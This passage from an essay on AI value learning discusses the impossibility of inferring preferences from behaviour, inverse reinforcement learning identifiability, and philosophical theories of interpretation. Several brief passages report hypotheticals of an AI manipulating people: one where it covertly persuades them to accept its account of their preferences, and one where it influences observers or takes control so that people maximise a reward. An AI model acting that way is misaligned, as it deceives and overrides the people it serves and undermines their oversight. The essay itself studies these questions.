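His explanation divides people's shared cognitive machinery into two hypothetical modules. An empathy module E takes in what somebody knows of a person's behaviour and returns an estimate of that person's preferences. A prediction module P uses the estimate to predict what the person will do. If everyone has nearly the same modules, two observers H and J who see K's behaviour h will reach similar conclusions, and so will K, who applies the same kind of module to a fuller record h* that includes K's own deliberations:

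E_H(h) ≈ E_J(h) ≈ E_K(h*).

On this account, K's agreement is not an independent check on the estimate, because K used the same kind of module to reach it. Successful prediction is not an independent check either, because E and P evolved together. People with E can infer preferences from behaviour, but the theorem is about observers without it. Armstrong suspects that some of his disagreements over the theorem are only about whether something as obvious as E counts as an assumption.

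Interpretive assumptions matter more when people build machines. Armstrong imagines programmers who collect examples of clickbait, train a neural network on them and adjust it until the results look decent. Clickbait is what people click on but don't really want to read, so the programmers use their own empathy modules to choose the examples and judge the results. As with researchers who adjust a formal model, he objects only if they don't realise they are doing this, because the system may fail where people disagree or situations become strange.

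One commenter replied that the same proof would show that computers have no files. Someone simulating a computer particle by particle would never need the concept of a file, and physics alone wouldn't determine which patterns of particles were files. But "files are what you see when you click on the file viewer" is a workable starting definition. The commenter thought that a similar assumption about people, that their actions serve their values better than most alternatives would, gives a meaningful though imperfect definition of values. That is a good reason not to despair over the theorem, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the assumption is itself normative.

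### The same argument applied to an observer

Neither Armstrong nor the critic worked out what the theorem implies when the unknown is an observer's way of interpreting people. The derivation below uses the same method as the original proof, but it is not from the literature.

Suppose Carol watches Alice play poker and comments on what she sees. Carol has an interpretive algorithm J, which turns Alice's behaviour into a judgement about what Alice wants. She also has a reporting rule Q, which turns her judgement into a statement, and which includes her honesty, her tact and her command of the language. Armstrong wanted to extract the assumptions in J. An AI that listens to Carol observes only T, the combined map from Alice's behaviour to Carol's statements:

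Q(J(behaviour)) = T(behaviour).

Suppose Alice knows she has the winning poker hand. If she calls, Carol says "She wants the money", and if she folds, Carol says "She wants to lose". Carol could make these statements under at least two different sets of interpretive assumptions.

| What Alice does | What plain Carol thinks | What inverted Carol thinks | What both say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Alice wants the money | Alice wants to lose | "She wants the money" |
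| Folds | Alice wants to lose | Alice wants the money | "She wants to lose" |

Plain Carol says what she thinks. Inverted Carol misreads Alice every time, and then says the opposite of what she thinks.

With two behaviours and two possible judgements, there are four interpretive algorithms. There are also four reporting rules, which makes sixteen combinations. Carol's statements rule out fourteen of them. An algorithm that reaches the same judgement whatever Alice does can't lead to two different statements, and each of the other two algorithms works with only one reporting rule. The two remaining combinations are plain Carol and inverted Carol, who disagree about Alice in every case.

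This count assumes that Carol's words depend only on her judgement. If she can also respond directly to what she sees, for example by repeating what everyone at the table says when somebody folds, all four algorithms fit. A reporting rule that doesn't depend on her judgement can be paired with any judgement, just as the indifferent planner can be paired with any reward function.

Hearing more from Carol doesn't help. If she is asked whether she meant what she said, her answer is another statement, which inverted Carol also reverses. Dave could vouch for her sincerity, but he has an interpretive algorithm and a reporting rule of his own. Asking more people extends the regress, which ends only when the listener assumes something about one of them.

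The problem with inverted Carol also arises in more ordinary cases. One manager thinks a former employee was careful and writes in a reference letter that he "took his time over things". Another thinks he was lazy but writes the same thing out of kindness. An AI could not infer from such letters whether managers interpret slow work as care or as laziness.

If we chose the simplest explanation, we would probably conclude that people think exactly what they say, so J is the same as T and Q just repeats the judgement. This explanation corresponds to the greedy planner in the table. It implies that every tactful remark is a sincere opinion, just as the greedy planner implies that the chess player wanted to lose her queen.

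The critic was therefore right about methods that use only what people say and do, because those data identify neither values nor interpretive assumptions. The derivation does not cover methods that look inside Carol's head, where plain and inverted Carol would presumably differ.

### Predicting statements without explaining them

The derivation does not prevent an AI from learning T. Alice's behaviour and Carol's statements are both observable, so the AI can learn the connection from examples and check its predictions against what Carol says next. It doesn't need to separate J from Q, because plain Carol and inverted Carol make the same statements. An AI could use this method to learn what most people would say about almost anyone's motives without resolving any of the ambiguities above.

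To use these predictions as a guide to Alice's values, the designers have to assume that the AI is listening to plain Carol, whose statements express her judgements, and that her judgements about Alice track Alice's values. More accurate prediction can't confirm either assumption, because the rival explanations predict the same statements. Both are normative assumptions, and the second is close to Armstrong's assumption that people's models of each other are informative.

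This weakens the charge of circularity. A predictor together with the two stipulations is a value-learning method, so the critic is right, in a sense, that extraction already requires one. But the designers can write the stipulations down without first solving value learning or interpreting anybody.

However, both stipulations are often false. People are tactful, repeat gossip, and misjudge each other. The stipulations therefore need exceptions, as the assumption about stated regret did, and the statements alone can't show which exceptions are right.

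The stipulations become riskier when the AI can influence what people do and say. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the purchases that people like the products. The buyers may be rational and now want the product, or they may want what they always wanted and the advertisement has overridden their planning. Armstrong and Mindermann class an action as overriding a person's reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. Applying that test requires first deciding what the reward function is. Even then, an AI that knew an irrational person's reward function would score better by taking control and making the person maximise it perfectly. An AI that judged its success by Carol's statements would likewise have a reason to influence Carol.

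### Does extraction save work?

Armstrong's reply that interpretive assumptions are reusable was an argument about cost, and a simple calculation shows how much it can establish. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 labelled examples to learn how people interpret each other, where each example describes somebody's behaviour and includes an observer's statement about what that person wants. It then needs 20 more labels for each new person. Suppose also that learning one person's values from scratch takes 200 labels. For n people the totals are

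10,000 + 20n with extraction, and 200n without it.

The two label counts are equal when n = 10,000/180, or about 55.6, so extraction takes fewer labels for 56 or more people. For 56 people, it takes 11,120 labels instead of 11,200. For one person, it takes 10,020 instead of 200, so the critic's doubts look reasonable in that case. For a million people, it takes about 20 million instead of 200 million.

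The saving depends on how much people's values and ways of interpreting each other have in common. If each new person needed 150 labels after the initial training, the break-even point would rise to 200 people, and if each needed 200 labels, extraction would never break even.

Reusability therefore reduces labour, but it doesn't make the initial step easier. With or without extraction, each label is somebody's statement about what a person wants, and the AI needs the same two stipulations before it can treat a label as evidence about values. If observers are systematically too charitable, an AI trained on 10,000 of their labels will learn the same bias very precisely.

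### What newer theory adds

Much of the theory since 2018 deals with an easier problem, in which the observer already has a planner. Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour, need a *behavioural model*, a planner that the researcher chooses in advance. Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices do much the same. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They find that both assume people maximise expected reward, apart from random influences the observer can't see, and that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour in both fields.

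The assumption can work well in narrow domains. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This fits Christiano's guess that simple error models might be good enough for driving from one point to another.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that supplying a planner leaves some ambiguity about the reward function, even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much remains under the three most common behavioural models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One model assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, and the other two assume different kinds of noisy optimality. If the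 person behaves as one of the noisy models assumes, the observer can recover a reward function that ranks all policies correctly in that environment. If the person behaves perfectly optimally, the observer learns which policies are best but usually not how the others rank.

*Potential shaping* is one ambiguity that remains. It adds a bonus to the reward when the person enters a state and subtracts a larger amount when they leave. If the increase exactly offsets how much the person discounts the future, the two cancel and the person's behaviour doesn't change, so an observer can't tell whether the shaping is there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same result for a standard noisy model, in which an expert's behaviour determines the reward function only up to potential shaping.

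The loan is harmless until somebody uses the reward function with a different discount rate. Then it has some net value, and because the loan can be any size, that value can outweigh everything the person cares about. This is why Skalse and Abate find that a slightly wrong discount rate can ruin the inference. They measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means two reward functions rank all policies identically. If the behavioural model has the wrong discount rate, or is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, they can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the discrepancy. They also can't guarantee that a reward function learned in one environment will work in another where actions have different effects.

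These are worst cases, and a practical algorithm may do better. But Skalse and Abate prove that a fixed rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the data, such as "take the simplest", can't restore the guarantee. If two reward functions produce the same data, the rule picks the same one whichever is correct. If the two require different actions from the AI, that choice must be wrong in at least one case. An observer could exclude enormous loans in advance, but that would be another assumption about what people value.

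Other errors in the planner do less harm. One of the noisy models still identifies the best policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their remaining choices. This condition holds for many imperfect people, but not for the chess player, who regularly falls into the same trap. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) framed the question as how accurate a behavioural model has to be before its results are usable. The answer suggests that the assumptions extracted under Armstrong's proposal would need to be very accurate about people's patience and about what they expect their actions to cause, but could be much rougher about how often they make mistakes.

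None of this overturns the impossibility proof, because the observer starts with the planner, which the proof shows can't be inferred from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing without a planner. Its method learns from several imperfect people without modelling how any of them makes mistakes. For each person, it needs only an upper limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. It keeps every reward function under which everyone stays within their limit, so adding people can only shrink the set. If the people are varied enough, the set can shrink to reward functions that lead to the right behaviour, even when nobody in the data behaves nearly that well.

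The limits have to come from outside the data, and Kim and colleagues assume that they are correct. They scale rewards so that nobody can fall short by more than 1, so a limit of 1 excludes nothing and every reward function fits again, as in the original theorem. A limit that is too generous for the chess player will let in reward functions on which she wants to lose her queen, and one that is too strict will exclude her real values. Still, a limit on how badly somebody does is a much smaller assumption than a complete planner.

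The same device would work on Carol, although Kim and colleagues do not consider observers. The designers could assume that her statements match her judgements at least 60% of the time. That would exclude inverted Carol, whose statements never match, and still allow for tact. This assumption is weaker than stipulating that all statements express judgements, but the designers can't tell from Carol's statements whether the right figure is 60% or 10%.

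## Philosophical accounts of how interpretation gets started

Philosophers of language knew of problems like inverted Carol long before Armstrong and the critic argued about them. They asked how anyone could interpret a speaker without already knowing the speaker's language, beliefs or desires. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who faces an unknown language and can observe only what its speakers do and what happens around them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that he concluded no translation would be uniquely correct. His student Donald Davidson turned the scenario into *radical interpretation*, in which an interpreter must work out both what people mean and what they believe.

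People call a sentence true because of what it means and what they believe, so an interpreter who knew either the meaning or the beliefs could work out the other. At the start, the interpreter knows neither. Desires add a third unknown, since people also speak to get what they want.

### Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson's essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973) uses the example of Kurt, who says "Es regnet". *Davidson: Radical Interpretation*, an exposition posted on The Philosophy Forum, goes through the argument. An interpreter can't use Kurt's beliefs or intentions as evidence, because she is trying to discover them. She can start from the fact that Kurt holds the sentence true, which she may be able to tell without knowing what it means. She notices that it is raining, and that other members of Kurt's community also hold the sentence true when it rains near them. So she guesses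 that when Kurt says "Es regnet", the sentence is true if and only if it is raining where he is.

Someone else might guess that "Es regnet" means "It is sunny". People also say it under dark clouds, which seems to refute this guess. But the speakers might all believe that the sun is shining whenever it rains. Their mistake would exactly cancel the mistranslation, just as inverted Carol's second error cancels her first.

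Davidson excludes this possibility with the *principle of charity*, which tells the interpreter to assume that speakers mostly believe what she would believe in the same circumstances. He needed, in his words, "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied" (quoted in Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*). The interpreter holds belief steady and works out what the sentences mean. Once she understands enough of them, she can find Kurt's individual mistakes, such as when he says "Es regnet" because a neighbour's hose is spraying the window.

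Davidson made charity a condition of having beliefs at all, not an optimistic guess about human nature. If an interpreter can't find a set of beliefs in a creature that are largely consistent and true by her own standards, she has no reason to think that it believes or says anything. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, concludes that any successful interpreter must find a speaker's beliefs largely true and largely like her own. She could not have learned this principle from observation, because she needed it before any observation counted as evidence about beliefs.

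The principle of charity works best where everyone can see the same facts. Kurt and the interpreter can both see the rain, so she can reasonably start by assuming that they agree about it. It is much less clear that she should assume they agree about what is worth having. Davidson did extend charity to values elsewhere, writing that an interpreter should try to find a person "a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. But Kurt can like what she dislikes without being mistaken, so disagreement about values gives her less reason to think she has misread him.

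### Grandy's principle of humanity

Maximising agreement sometimes gives the wrong answer even about beliefs. Richard Grandy showed this in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973) with the example of Paul, who arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, but that man is not a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wants Paul to be right as often as possible will take him to mean the man in the garden. But Paul means the man in front of him, as anyone at the party would understand, and he is wrong about both the man's drink and his profession.

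Under Grandy's *principle of humanity*, the interpreter should attribute to Paul a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is as similar to her own as possible. She would have mistaken the water for a martini too, so she attributes that mistake to him. She wouldn't have been talking about the man in the garden, whom neither of them has seen, so she assumes Paul isn't either.

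Humanity therefore includes a rough mistake model, which crude charity lacks. The interpreter expects other people to go wrong where she would. This works well for Paul's case, but it limits her to errors she can recognise from her own. A chess player who has lost her queen to a familiar trap will immediately recognise the mistake when another player falls into it. But if everyone in a community shares a bias that nobody has noticed, they have no reason under humanity to call it a mistake.

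### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more information. She knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the history of every particle in his body and how he would have moved in other circumstances. She therefore knows his entire policy and everything that physically happens in his brain. From these facts she must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences.

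Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind, not how a real investigator could discover those facts. He used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise that question. He answered that an interpretation is correct if it fits the physical facts and conforms, more or less, to the principles of our common-sense theory of persons. He listed six principles, and warned that some might be redundant and that he might have missed others.

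| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation of Karl |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he behaves |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say things only when they are true, and expects the same of the people he talks to |
| Generativity | A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
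| Manifestation | What he could be brought to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis refined charity so that Karl doesn't have to share our opinions. He required only that some common way of learning would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. Some common set of basic values should also produce our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with his. Karl may then want a medicine that we think is useless, because he has heard that it works and wants to be healthy, as we do. Even this holds only approximately, since upbringing can change basic values. Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel. Lewis answered the complaint that this standard is only our opinion by asking, "Better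 we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

These principles can conflict, and the best interpretation balances them. In the earlier chess example, Rationalization alone allows the interpreter to say that the player wanted to lose her queen. Charity counts against this, since hardly anyone plays chess wanting that. Interpreting her as wanting to win and wrongly believing the move is safe satisfies both principles fairly well. Lewis admitted that some cases have no best balance. His example was a compulsive thief, whose confused desires might support several compromises.

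Lewis's Manifestation Principle connects what Karl says with what he believes. Lewis thought there should be a matching principle for desires, where value learning most needs help, but he did not see how to state one. Armstrong's assumption that stated regret is accurate would be one candidate, and its exceptions suggest why Lewis found the principle hard to state.

One method Lewis considered, built around Davidson's work, is a form of bootstrapping. The interpreter first uses charity to guess Karl's beliefs and desires. She infers from this guess when he probably has no reason to lie, so she can find out which of his own sentences he believes. She uses these to work out what his sentences mean and to revise her account of his beliefs, and then uses his behaviour to revise her account of his desires. If the new account changes her view of when he was lying, she repeats the process until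 nothing changes. Lewis hoped the result would stabilise after a few rounds, provided the first guess didn't matter too much, but did not prove that it would.

Lewis preferred a different order, in which the interpreter starts with all of Karl's behaviour and evidence, treating his speech as just more behaviour. She uses charity and rationalization to find his beliefs and desires, and only then works out what his words mean. Lewis thought Davidson's approach relied too heavily on sentences and neglected what people reveal by acting.

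### Why rational behaviour is not enough

Without charity, the other constraints on Karl's beliefs and desires allow him to have widely different values. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gave a short proof of this for a simplified picture in which Karl always does what he expects to turn out best. The proof uses possible outcomes that are alike in everything Karl will ever observe or do, because an interpreter can swap the probabilities and values he assigns to them without changing his behaviour.

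In an invented example, Karl puts a coin in a charity's collecting box and will never learn what happens to it. The money may feed a child or buy a weapon. Keeping the coin would be worth 0 to him.

| | Probability and value of feeding a child | Probability and value of buying a weapon | Expected value of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind Karl | 0.9 and 10 | 0.1 and −10 | 8 |
| Perverse Karl | 0.1 and −10 | 0.9 and 10 | 8 |

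Both Karls give the coin, and both would give up anything worth less than 8 to do so. Perverse Karl hopes to arm somebody, and believes against all the evidence that he probably will. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows planners that no one would take seriously, but both Karls are perfectly rational, so requiring rationality doesn't remove the ambiguity.

Lewis also assumed that the interpreter knows how Karl's internal states cause one another and cause his behaviour. His proof makes little use of this knowledge, since it tests an interpretation only by the behaviour that Karl's states would produce after each possible course of evidence. He conjectured, without proving it, that perverse interpretations would still fit if the details he had left out were restored. If he is right, the causal organisation of a brain does not reveal values by itself.

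*New Work for a Theory of Universals* excludes perverse interpretations by relying on charity or humanity, together with a presumption that people think about fairly natural properties. An interpreter should suppose that Karl wants a long life, not that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. The same presumption applies to arithmetic. Someone could intend to "quadd", which is the same as adding for small numbers but always gives 5 for large ones. If nothing in their behaviour or their brain favours either reading, Lewis says they intend to add, because addition is the more natural operation.

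This presumption excludes contrived desires, much as simplicity counted against the contrived planners in the example of the sword and the phone. It doesn't exclude perverse Karl, because wanting to buy weapons is about as natural as wanting to feed children. The part of charity that counts against him is its standard for which desires and beliefs are reasonable for somebody with his life.

Lewis was confident that the constraints would be sufficient once philosophers had found them all. In 1974 he said, as a matter of faith, that if anyone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect but different accounts of Karl's mind, this would only show that some constraints were still missing. The philosopher Timothy McCarthy later found that the constraints suggested by Davidson and Lewis do allow many incompatible interpretations, even of a very simple language. Much as Lewis had recommended,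 he argued that a modest set of further principles could resolve the ambiguity.

### Starting with a principle

Davidson, Grandy and Lewis all escape the circle by adopting a principle before they interpret anybody, rather than extracting it from the person being interpreted or from other observers. This counts against the strongest version of the bootstrapping objection, that extraction can never begin because it needs its own results. An interpreter who starts with charity can make a first guess about Carol's beliefs, use it to interpret some of her remarks about Alice, and then improve both the guess and the interpretation.

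It also supports the critic, since the starting assumption has to come from somewhere other than the data. Lewis discussed a similar difficulty in Hilary Putnam's argument about what words refer to. If somebody announces a rule to fix the reference of their words, the words of the announcement need interpreting too. Asking Carol whether she meant what she said fails for the same reason. Lewis agreed that nobody can lift themselves by their bootstraps, but added that "we are off the ground, so there must be another way to fly." He concluded that something constrains interpretation whether or not anyone has announced it.

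If Lewis is right about where the constraints come from, people can also obtain some of them without extraction. He called the common-sense theory of persons a mass of platitudes that everybody shares, and wanted to keep specialised science out of it. People who already hold the platitudes can write them down, as he did. But the platitudes are very general. None gives the size of the anchoring effect or predicts when a grateful nephew is only being polite, and Armstrong hoped to extract judgements of that kind.

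A harder problem is that all these principles use the interpreter as the standard. Under the principle of charity, she expects others to hold roughly her own beliefs, and under the principle of humanity, she expects their minds to be patterned like hers. This is sensible when one human interprets another, but an interpreter with a very different mind would misread people this way. It would have to assume that people resemble one another, and then learn what they usually believe and want in a given situation. The principle of humanity points such an interpreter to human assumptions but doesn't specify what they are.

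### Do people use a theory of each other at all?

Grandy suggested that people predict each other by considering what they themselves would do with the other person's beliefs and desires. In the 1980s Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed this idea into the *simulation* account of mindreading (also called theory of mind). On their account, people use their own minds as the model and don't need a theory of how minds work. To predict a friend, someone imagines being in the friend's situation, pretends to have the friend's beliefs and desires, and lets her own decision-making run without acting on the decision it produces. She then attributes that decision to the friend.

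Goldman used a question from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two travellers reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone they asked said that the second traveller would be more upset. It seems unlikely that all these people know a law about near misses and disappointment, since they can answer by imagining both scenes and noticing which is worse.

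If mindreading works this way, there may be no list of interpretive assumptions to extract. The information about near misses is in the same machinery that would make the person answering the question feel upset at the airport, not in a stored belief about other people. Copying what people assume about each other would then mean copying much of how they think and feel about everything else.

Defenders of the rival *theory-theory* hold that people do rely on a body of information about minds, although they can't state most of it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued for this view in 1992. Few English speakers could write down the rules of grammar they follow, so people's inability to list what they know about minds is weak evidence that they lack such knowledge. Stich and Nichols also pointed to cases in which people predict others badly. Ellen Langer had found that people who chose their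 own lottery ticket wanted several times as much money to sell it as people who were given one. People who hear about the experiment generally don't expect this gap. They should expect it if they predict by running their own decision-making on the same situation, since that should produce the same odd preference, but they might miss it if they rely on a mistaken theory.

Simulationists replied that imagining a situation from a short description leaves out features that affect the people in it, so even an accurate simulator will make mistakes if its inputs are poor. This reply is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any failed prediction could be due to poor inputs.

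Daniel Dennett raised a different doubt, that pretending to be another person might depend on hidden knowledge of people. If he makes believe that he is a suspension bridge and asks himself what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much he knows about bridges. Goldman answered that simulating a bridge does require a theory, because nobody works like a bridge. But if two people's minds work in the same way and start from the same states, he argued, one can run through the same process as the other without knowing how it works.

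This is a good answer, but the condition about starting states brings back some assumptions. When Alice calls at poker, Bob can simulate her by pretending to want money and expect a win, or by pretending to want to lose and expect a loss. He will find himself inclined to call either way, so simulation alone can't show him which Alice he is playing against. He must already expect poker players to want money more often than they want to lose. He also has to keep his knowledge of his own cards out of the pretence and allow for ways she differs from him.

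Simulation therefore probably shortens the list of assumptions but doesn't eliminate it. A commenter under *Figuring out what Alice wants* pointed out that such a short list is little use without a human mind to run the simulation on. Armstrong makes a similar point about the empathy machinery that people share. He compares using it to predict people with believing that a thunderstorm means Thor is angry, an explanation that comes naturally to people but is far more complex than electromagnetism. If interpretation relies on a tacit theory, somebody might one day write the information down, whereas if it relies on simulation, they would need to build or borrow a large part of a human mind.

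### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong wrote *Preferences as an instinctive stance* in reply to a commenter who doubted that the impossibility proof applied to real people. The commenter granted that simplicity can't rule out the sign-flipped pair, but suggested that it might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who tries to bring about bad ones and always fails. Armstrong answered that these are two interpretations of the same physical person, and that no fact about the world favours either.

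He compares this with Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett's earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A chess program qualifies if treating it as wanting to win helps an opponent anticipate its moves.

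Armstrong's preference stance has a different purpose, which is to find out what someone wants in order to help them get it. The most useful stance for prediction may be useless for this. He imagines a superintelligent AI that has seen all the world's video feeds, read all of social science and learned to predict people perfectly, yet might still conclude that they are fully rational. Armstrong adds, "It would not be wrong." He therefore sees getting our empathy machinery into an AI as part of the challenge.

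The natural realist reply is that people can be wrong about each other. If Bob is sure that Alice only wants his money, but she is losing to him on purpose, then he is mistaken about her and hasn't merely taken an unusual stance towards her. Parents misjudge their children, and whole communities have misjudged people they took to be content. It is hard to make sense of these mistakes if there was nothing to get right.

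Lewis, who in *Reduction of Mind* called himself a realist about the mind, could explain such mistakes without adding any hidden facts. Alice's desires are whatever the best interpretation attributes to her, even if no one has thought of that interpretation. Bob is wrong because another interpretation is better than his. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) adds that the relevant interpretation is the best one for a person's whole kind, across many individuals and circumstances.

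Lewis illustrated this with a pocket calculator. In a certain model, a particular hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. Lewis said that a defective calculator in the same state still has the number in register 17, even though the state does something else there. In the same way, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even if nothing he does would suggest it. This is useful for interpreting people who are bad at pursuing what they want, but it requires deciding which kind Karl belongs to. The best interpretation may differ depending on whether he counts as a human being or as a member of some smaller group. Lewis accepted that Karl's desires could be indeterminate in such cases.

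Armstrong can also explain most ordinary mistakes. Bob would change his mind if he saw Alice's cards or heard her talk to a friend, so he is wrong by the standards of his own stance. Armstrong and Lewis agree that physical facts determine what Alice wants only in combination with some principles, and both take those principles from ordinary human practice. They disagree about the AI that thinks everyone is rational. For Armstrong, it has taken a different stance from ours. Lewis would presumably say that it is wrong about desires, because charity is part of what the word "desire" means, and an AI that dropped charity would no longer be talking about desires. If so, there are facts about what Alice wants. The realist reply therefore explains error, but it does not solve the practical problem, because an interpreter will look for those facts only if it uses our concept of desire, and somebody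 has to give it that concept.

### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 research agenda took his position further, writing that humans are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified model of them. Once designers have chosen a model and a procedure for learning values, there are no actual preferences left for an AI to check its answer against. On this view, the aim was always to model humans as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed at least enough to speak of "synthesising" a person's preferences and to avoid speaking of "learning" them.

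The proposal partly answers the critic's worry that an observer may now think someone has values X but would conclude on reflection that they have values Y. It lets the person whose values are in question decide, rather than the observer. Many people have views about how others should interpret them. They would like others to discount what they say when drunk, to believe their considered opinions over their passing moods, and to make allowances for ignorance. Someone who holds such views has supplied part of a mistake model of themselves. If Alice would rather Bob, the observer, relied on what he concluded after a week's thought than on his first impression, that is a reason to prefer Y.

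But Alice's wish to be modelled in a certain way is one of her preferences, so an interpreter has to infer it from the same ambiguous evidence as everything else. Her request to be treated as someone who plays for money may be sincere, or it may be part of her plan to lose to Bob without his noticing. She may also change her mind about how she wants people to see her, and then the interpreter faces the same choice between X and Y about that wish.

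An interpreter could try to avoid this by looking for a self-endorsing model, one in which the person described would want to be modelled that way. (The commenter did not propose this test.) In one model, Alice wants money and wants people to treat her as someone who wants money. In another, she wants to lose to Bob and wants people to treat her accordingly. Both models pass, so the test can't establish which is right. In a third, she wants money but is ashamed of it, and would hate to be modelled as greedy. This model fails, although it could well be the account her closest friends would give. Like one of Lewis's constraints, the test rules out some interpretations, but an interpreter would need other constraints as well to settle on one.

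People's wishes about how others model them can also change under pressure. Armstrong expected many people to reject an AI's account of their preferences just because a machine had produced it. He suggested that, if the account was safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting it. One reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI even less. An AI that is allowed to change how people want to be modelled can also make almost any model of them match their wishes.

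## Looking inside the agent: constructed algorithms and brain data

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who knows everything a person would do but nothing about how the person decides. Armstrong's main way around the theorem is to examine that decision process. Two agents can act alike for different reasons, and the steps each goes through may show what those reasons are. He tried this on a few lines of code, where every step is visible, and hoped that researchers could eventually do something similar with brains.

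*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists three ways to find out what is in someone's mental model. An observer can read the model directly, watch for the regret and surprise that appear when events differ from its predictions, or trust certain statements, such as what a sober, relaxed person confides to an impersonal computer. The theorem doesn't apply to direct reading, but it does apply to the other two methods. Showing regret and confiding in a computer are part of a person's policy, so two people with the same policy would do both in the same way.

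### Alice as an algorithm

Armstrong's algorithm plays Alice's last hand of poker. Its inputs are her own cards, the five shared cards on the table and Bob's behaviour during the hand. It has two heuristics for estimating her chance of winning. The first, h₁, assumes that Bob holds random cards, so it depends only on how good her hand is. The second, h₂, goes by how Bob is behaving. A weight a, between 0 and 1, determines how much each heuristic counts:

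P = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂.

If P > 0.5, the algorithm calls. Otherwise it folds.

Alice has four tens, so h₁ is high, say 0.99. Bob has played confidently, so h₂ is low, say 0.2. Both values are invented. Changing the weight changes what Alice seems to believe about the hand, while reversing the comparison sign, so that she calls when P < 0.5, changes what she seems to want.

| Sign | Weight a | P | Action | Natural reading |
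|---|---|---|---|---|
| > | 1 | 0.99 | Calls | Wants the money and expects to win |
| > | 0 | 0.2 | Folds | Wants the money and expects to lose |
| < | 1 | 0.99 | Folds | Wants to lose and expects to win |
| < | 0 | 0.2 | Calls | Wants to lose and expects to lose |

These are the four Alices of the original example. An observer who sees only a call can't tell which of two Alices made it, but could tell from a single symbol in the code.

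The two Alices who call here would act differently in other hands. If Bob looked worried and h₂ rose to 0.8, the money-seeker who relies on her cards would still call, but the Alice who wants to lose and relies on Bob's manner would fold. A strict test of Armstrong's idea needs two algorithms that agree in every hand. Such a pair is easy to build, although he does not discuss it. Let Q = 1 − P, and let Alice call whenever Q < 0.5. She now plays every hand exactly as the first algorithm in the table would with the same weight. An observer who labels Q "my chance of winning" will conclude that she wants to lose and misjudges every hand, while one who labels it "my chance of losing" will conclude that she wants to win and judges well. Both observers have read all the code, but the ambiguity between plain and inverted Carol remains, now in how to label a variable inside the algorithm.

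The code does contain a clue to what Q measures, since Q falls when Alice's cards improve. Armstrong uses the same kind of clue for h₁, whose output rises with the quality of her hand, so he sees little room for dispute about what it measures. By that reasoning, Q measures her chance of losing, and she wants to win. This assumes that a variable represents whatever it reliably varies with. It is a kind of charity applied to the parts of a mind, because it presumes they mostly track the world correctly. It can distinguish agents that behave identically, but it is still an assumption.

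The second heuristic is harder to interpret. The code shows only that h₂ depends on how confident Bob appears. If Alice regards Bob as a skilled bluffer, his confidence suggests weak cards, and a value of h₂ that seemed to mean "I am probably losing" actually means "I am probably winning". An Alice who relies on h₂ and has the > sign will still fold, but she now folds a hand she expects to win. The same code can therefore describe an Alice who wants money or one who wants to lose, depending on how she interprets Bob's confidence.

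Armstrong suggests that more detail could settle this. It would be more reasonable to read h₂ as an estimate of Alice's chance of winning if the algorithm corrected h₂ after each hand, so that a confident manner counted as a stronger sign of good cards whenever Bob turned out to have had them. The same would be true if h₂ also rose when Alice's own cards were better. Armstrong thinks that only a few interpretations of an agent's parts will make sense when its internal structure is rich enough and it deals well enough with the real world.

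### A player with a bad model of her partner

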